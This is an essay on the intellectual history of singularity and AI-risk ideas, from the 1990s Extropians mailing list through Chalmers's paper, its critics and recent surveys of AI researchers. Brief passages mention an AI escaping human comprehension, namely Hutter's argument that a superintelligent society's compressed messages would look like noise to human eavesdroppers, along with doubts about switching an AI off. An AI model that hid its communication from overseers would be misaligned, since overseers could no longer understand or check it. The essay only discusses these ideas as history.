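In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted a timeline of early ideas about the danger from AI under his LessWrong name, lukeprog. Several entries anticipate positions that Yudkowsky later defended on the Extropians list. Good suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve philosophical problems, including ethics. Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity had little choice but to rush towards intelligent machines, because a deadly virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later. In 1974, nearly twenty years before Vinge's talk, Julius Lukasiewicz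 wrote that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

Muehlhauser credited the Extropians list with many important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others developed in their public writings. But his timeline stops in 1993, so it gives no examples. He thought the posts before 1998 were private, until Dai noticed that the files he had collected included posts from 1996 and 1997. Those files include Sullivan's first exchange with Yudkowsky.

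Dai doubted that the timeline was worth writing, because knowing who first had an idea doesn't help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that assistants had done most of the work, and that the history could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good forgotten idea, but he found none. His point about independence is the strongest, because if ten people separately conclude that AI is dangerous, that is better evidence than if all ten read it on the same list.

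Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, wrote that he was constantly surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk the Extropians' mailing list had covered in 1996. This is evidence that the group discussed these topics early. He also claimed that the Extropians influence much of today's online intellectual culture. The best support for this claim is the members he lists, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, who took their ideas with them when they moved to blogs and universities.

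More has made larger claims. He wrote on the Roots of Progress newsletter's site that the novelist Charles Stross credited the many ideas in *Accelerando* to years of reading the list. This account is second-hand, but Stross did post to the list in 2000, five years before the novel came out. In the same passage, More stated that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, which nobody has established.

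In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the event, and its writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". He felt that the same people were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s. But Yudkowsky had changed sides since 1999, when he wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, before nanotechnology killed everyone. He now wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More warned about the harm of delay, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help.

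The old question about understanding also came up in a new form when Yudkowsky called today's language models black boxes whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The Mindplex writer replied that every sufficiently complex system, including other people, is a black box to some degree. Both were talking about what humans can understand in practice, so neither remark depends on what a person could do with unlimited time and paper.

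Historians can't always rely on the debate's participants to know where an idea came from. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that destroys humanity in order to make paperclips. Bostrom later made the idea famous.

### Critics on the blogs

The critic Dale Carrico, a former student of rhetoric at Berkeley, thought the whole discussion was theology in disguise. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he matched three traditional attributes of God with three futurist hopes, and each hope with a down-to-earth alternative.

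| Attribute of God | Futurist hope | Carrico's alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported beliefs in science, ethics and politics |
| Omnipotence | Greatly increased powers, often a very long life | Healthcare and culture based on consent |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Public investment and shared problem-solving |

He argued that the hopes get their emotional force from the first column and any practical sense they have from the third. He thought people could take part in the politics of technology without joining a "Robot Cult".

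One commenter was wary of applying that label to everyone who thought strong AI was possible this century and extremely important. The commenter also objected that present choices depend on forecasts. For example, they argued, if today's five-year-olds may live for a thousand years but today's fifty-year-olds won't, that is a reason to put more effort into saving the children. Carrico replied that he was not against foresight, but wanted it to start from the diversity of people with a stake in the present.

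Carrico's scheme may explain why some people find superintelligence attractive, but a comforting belief can still be true. The scheme also fits some Extropians badly. Another commenter quoted the writer Damien Broderick, who had complained on the list that defining immortality as being unable to die was "crypto-religious", and who pointed out that anything made of parts can break.

In a January 2011 blog post, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and former Extropian, also called the Singularity basically a religious idea, but he gave technical reasons. He accepted that computers help to design better computers, and that growth might be faster than exponential for a while. He argued that such growth has to level off in the long run, because computation needs particles and the number within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. A commenter replied that the physical limits are so high that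 they might as well be infinite. Szabo was right about the long run, but his limit leaves room for an enormous change first. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> could double its speed 118 times before reaching that limit.

Szabo also expected specialised programs to beat any general intelligence in the market, as calculators had beaten people at arithmetic. That prediction has held up poorly, since people now use the same general-purpose models for work as different as writing code and proving theorems. In a remark directly relevant to the universality claim, he wrote that one human mind cannot fully understand even one other, for reasons of information theory. He was right if "fully" means holding every detail of the other mind, but Sandberg's definition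 of understanding requires only a useful description.

Egan replied with satire in his novel *Zendegi* (2010). It includes a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, whose members expect a self-improving program to become godlike within weeks or hours, and a character who promotes a website called Overpowering Falsehood. These plainly parody the Singularity Institute and Overcoming Bias, which is good evidence that Egan knew their ideas and thought little of them.

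When readers discussed Egan's views on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, they did not all side with the institute, and they openly disagreed about Yudkowsky's oldest claim. Several objected to Egan's claim that humans are on an equal footing with any other reasoning being. One doubted that humans lacked only extra memory, and another pointed out that a faster thinker could win a contract by bidding first. But one reader thought Egan might well be right, and would not bet on a godlike intelligence.

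### Chalmers and the philosophers

Bostrom argued early on, in the academic journal *Futures*, that there was a substantial chance of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, and he answered five commentators in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. The best-known philosophical treatment came later, from David Chalmers, who is famous for his work on consciousness. In *The Singularity* (2010), he noted that most discussion since Good had taken place outside universities, in places such as Internet forums, and thought the idea's speculative flavour might have put academics off.

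David Chalmers restated Good's argument in three steps: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to superintelligence. Each step holds only if nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban gets in the way. The last step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called a proportionality thesis. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one before, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the gains halve each time, growth stops at a bottleneck, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 model.

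Chalmers is the clearest case of the online debates influencing an academic. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled finding the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, where he also first saw the idea that intelligence and speed might explode together. But he had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s, and he had come across Moravec's work, so the basic argument was not new to him.

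The 2010 paper quotes Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's Law but credits the mathematician Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument in 1985. A footnote adds that Yudkowsky had marked his essay "obsolete". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, quotes the same lines and presents them as the most compelling argument for a singularity, although Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 1998 that they were only an illustration.

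The Copernican conclusion appears in Chalmers's 2010 paper as a point about evolution. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. Like the argument from the timing of civilisation, this supports the existence of better minds, but not of incomprehensible ones. He defined superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition doesn't establish whether we would understand such a mind as little as mice understand us.

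Computability came up mainly as an objection to AI. Chalmers answered Lucas and Penrose by saying that if the brain uses some process no computer can simulate, engineers might build that process into a machine. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord then argued that a machine at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence and computational power are different things. He added that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be within the Turing limit, and that Bringsjord had given no reason to think any human was near the top of that range. The same answer works against Wiedermann, and it poses a problem for anyone who infers a limit on minds directly from Turing's results.

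Hutter's paper comes closest to the dispute between Sullivan and Yudkowsky. He assumed that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, a stronger assumption than Sullivan needed, and still concluded that people outside an intelligence explosion would not understand it. At first they could record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. The insiders would also compress their information, which removes its patterns. A million symbols of 010101, for example, shrink to a short instruction to repeat 01. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an eavesdropper would find no patterns to help decipher it.

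This is a good argument that outsiders could not understand such a society by watching it. It does not refute the universality claim, because someone with the decompression method and enough time could recover the message. Hutter allowed that insiders might feed information to humans slowly, but he thought a brain's limited capacity would soon end intelligent conversation.

The journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his count, about four endorsed a singularity as likely, eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. He left one unclassified. Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail, and none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the question. The count is a poor guide to academic opinion because the journal had solicited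 the commentaries, only nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, and some contributors, including Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel and Broderick, had been debating the subject for years.

The LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, welcomed the article, pointing out that people who took the idea seriously could now cite a peer-reviewed work by a leading philosopher. In the comments, one reader suggested that any well-designed AI would converge on a universal morality. Yudkowsky had told the Extropians something very similar in 1996, but now other readers objected at once, and the commenter complained that they were treating him as if he didn't know the standard arguments.

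The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations for Chalmers's paper, which may include citations by critics. Aaronson, who had rejected the idea of incomprehensible AIs in 2008, was fairly sympathetic to believers in the Singularity in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), describing them as "taking conventional thinking about physics and the brain to its logical conclusion". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) still found that a proper debate on the merits had not taken place. Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the case for scepticism. His criticism and the proportionality thesis are both about growth. The philosophers gave much less attention to the separate question of whether humans could follow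 a superintelligence's thoughts.

### Studies by outsiders

Scholars of religion and politics have studied the believers rather than the arguments. For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci read popular books by roboticists such as Moravec, spent time at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and did fieldwork in the virtual world Second Life. He found that the books share a structure with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, including a corrupt present world, a coming transformation and new bodies for the saved. His method can show that the resemblance exists and that some people find it meaningful but, like Carrico's scheme, can't show whether the predictions are wrong.

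In a 2021 article in *History and Theory*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier compared the stories that transhumanists tell about future change. She took part of her title, "Staring into the Singularity", from Yudkowsky's essay. Close reading like hers works well for finding differences between writers whom outsiders tend to lump together, but it can't measure how many people agreed with each of them.

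Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the more recent culture of AI safety by looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one that sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge. Their study is useful evidence of how ideas spread through institutions after the period of the lists, but it can't be used to trace a particular argument back to 1996. A claim that spreads through a close-knit community may also still be correct.

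In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, in which the E stands for Extropianism and the S for singularitarianism, and traced the group's ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence consists of shared people, texts and values. In an interview with Mindplex, Torres said that existential risk was initially defined as anything that might prevent a "posthuman civilization". This is partly right, because Bostrom's 2002 paper defined it as the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, but he described three of his four types in terms of posthumanity.

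Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* grants that the concept can help outsiders who don't know where Silicon Valley's debates come from. But it objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The mailing lists support this objection, because people who shared a list probably read each other but did not necessarily agree. Hibbard wanted government regulation of AI while Yudkowsky was planning to evade it, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether to give AI human values at all.

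### Sceptics and surveys among AI researchers

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, argued against runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises two of his objections. The first is that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Vinge had used a speeded-up dog to suggest that something better than speed might exist, while Walsh used it to argue that faster computers need not be more intelligent. The second objection turns the Copernican argument against believers in the singularity, who usually make it themselves, by saying they are too human-centred when they treat the human level as the point where self-improvement takes off.

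The Copernican analogy is a fair objection to anyone who simply assumes a threshold at the human level. But there is a practical reason to expect something to change around that level, because humans currently design AI, and a machine that matched them could join in the work. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out that Walsh denied only that exponential growth had to follow, not that AI would become superhuman. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh but leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen.

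Yampolskiy's later catalogue of scepticism about AI risk lists the impossibility of superintelligence as one technical objection among many, alongside the belief that people could always switch an AI off. It also covers objections about priorities and ethics. So computability arguments survived, but as a small part of the case against worrying about AI. The catalogue can't show how many people hold each view.

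Surveys can show, within limits, how researchers received these arguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development, then asked how likely the resulting feedback was to make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer was "41–60%", as it had been in 2016. Only 299 people answered this question in the latest round, and they did so before METR measured any acceleration. The two related questions covered how much faster progress would become and whether AI would outperform humans in every profession, but none of the three covered whether people could understand the result.

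*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) selected people from leading AI companies and people who had published on recursive improvement, aiming for a range of opinions. Its sample can therefore show what experts disagree about, but not how many hold each view. Many participants considered automated AI research the field's most urgent risk, but they disagreed about when an intelligence explosion might happen and whether it was possible.

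According to the same study, ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a 2026 workshop on AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky proposed such a program, which he called "seed AI", in the 1990s, but researchers who now use AI to write their code would have had reason to study the subject even if they had never heard of him.
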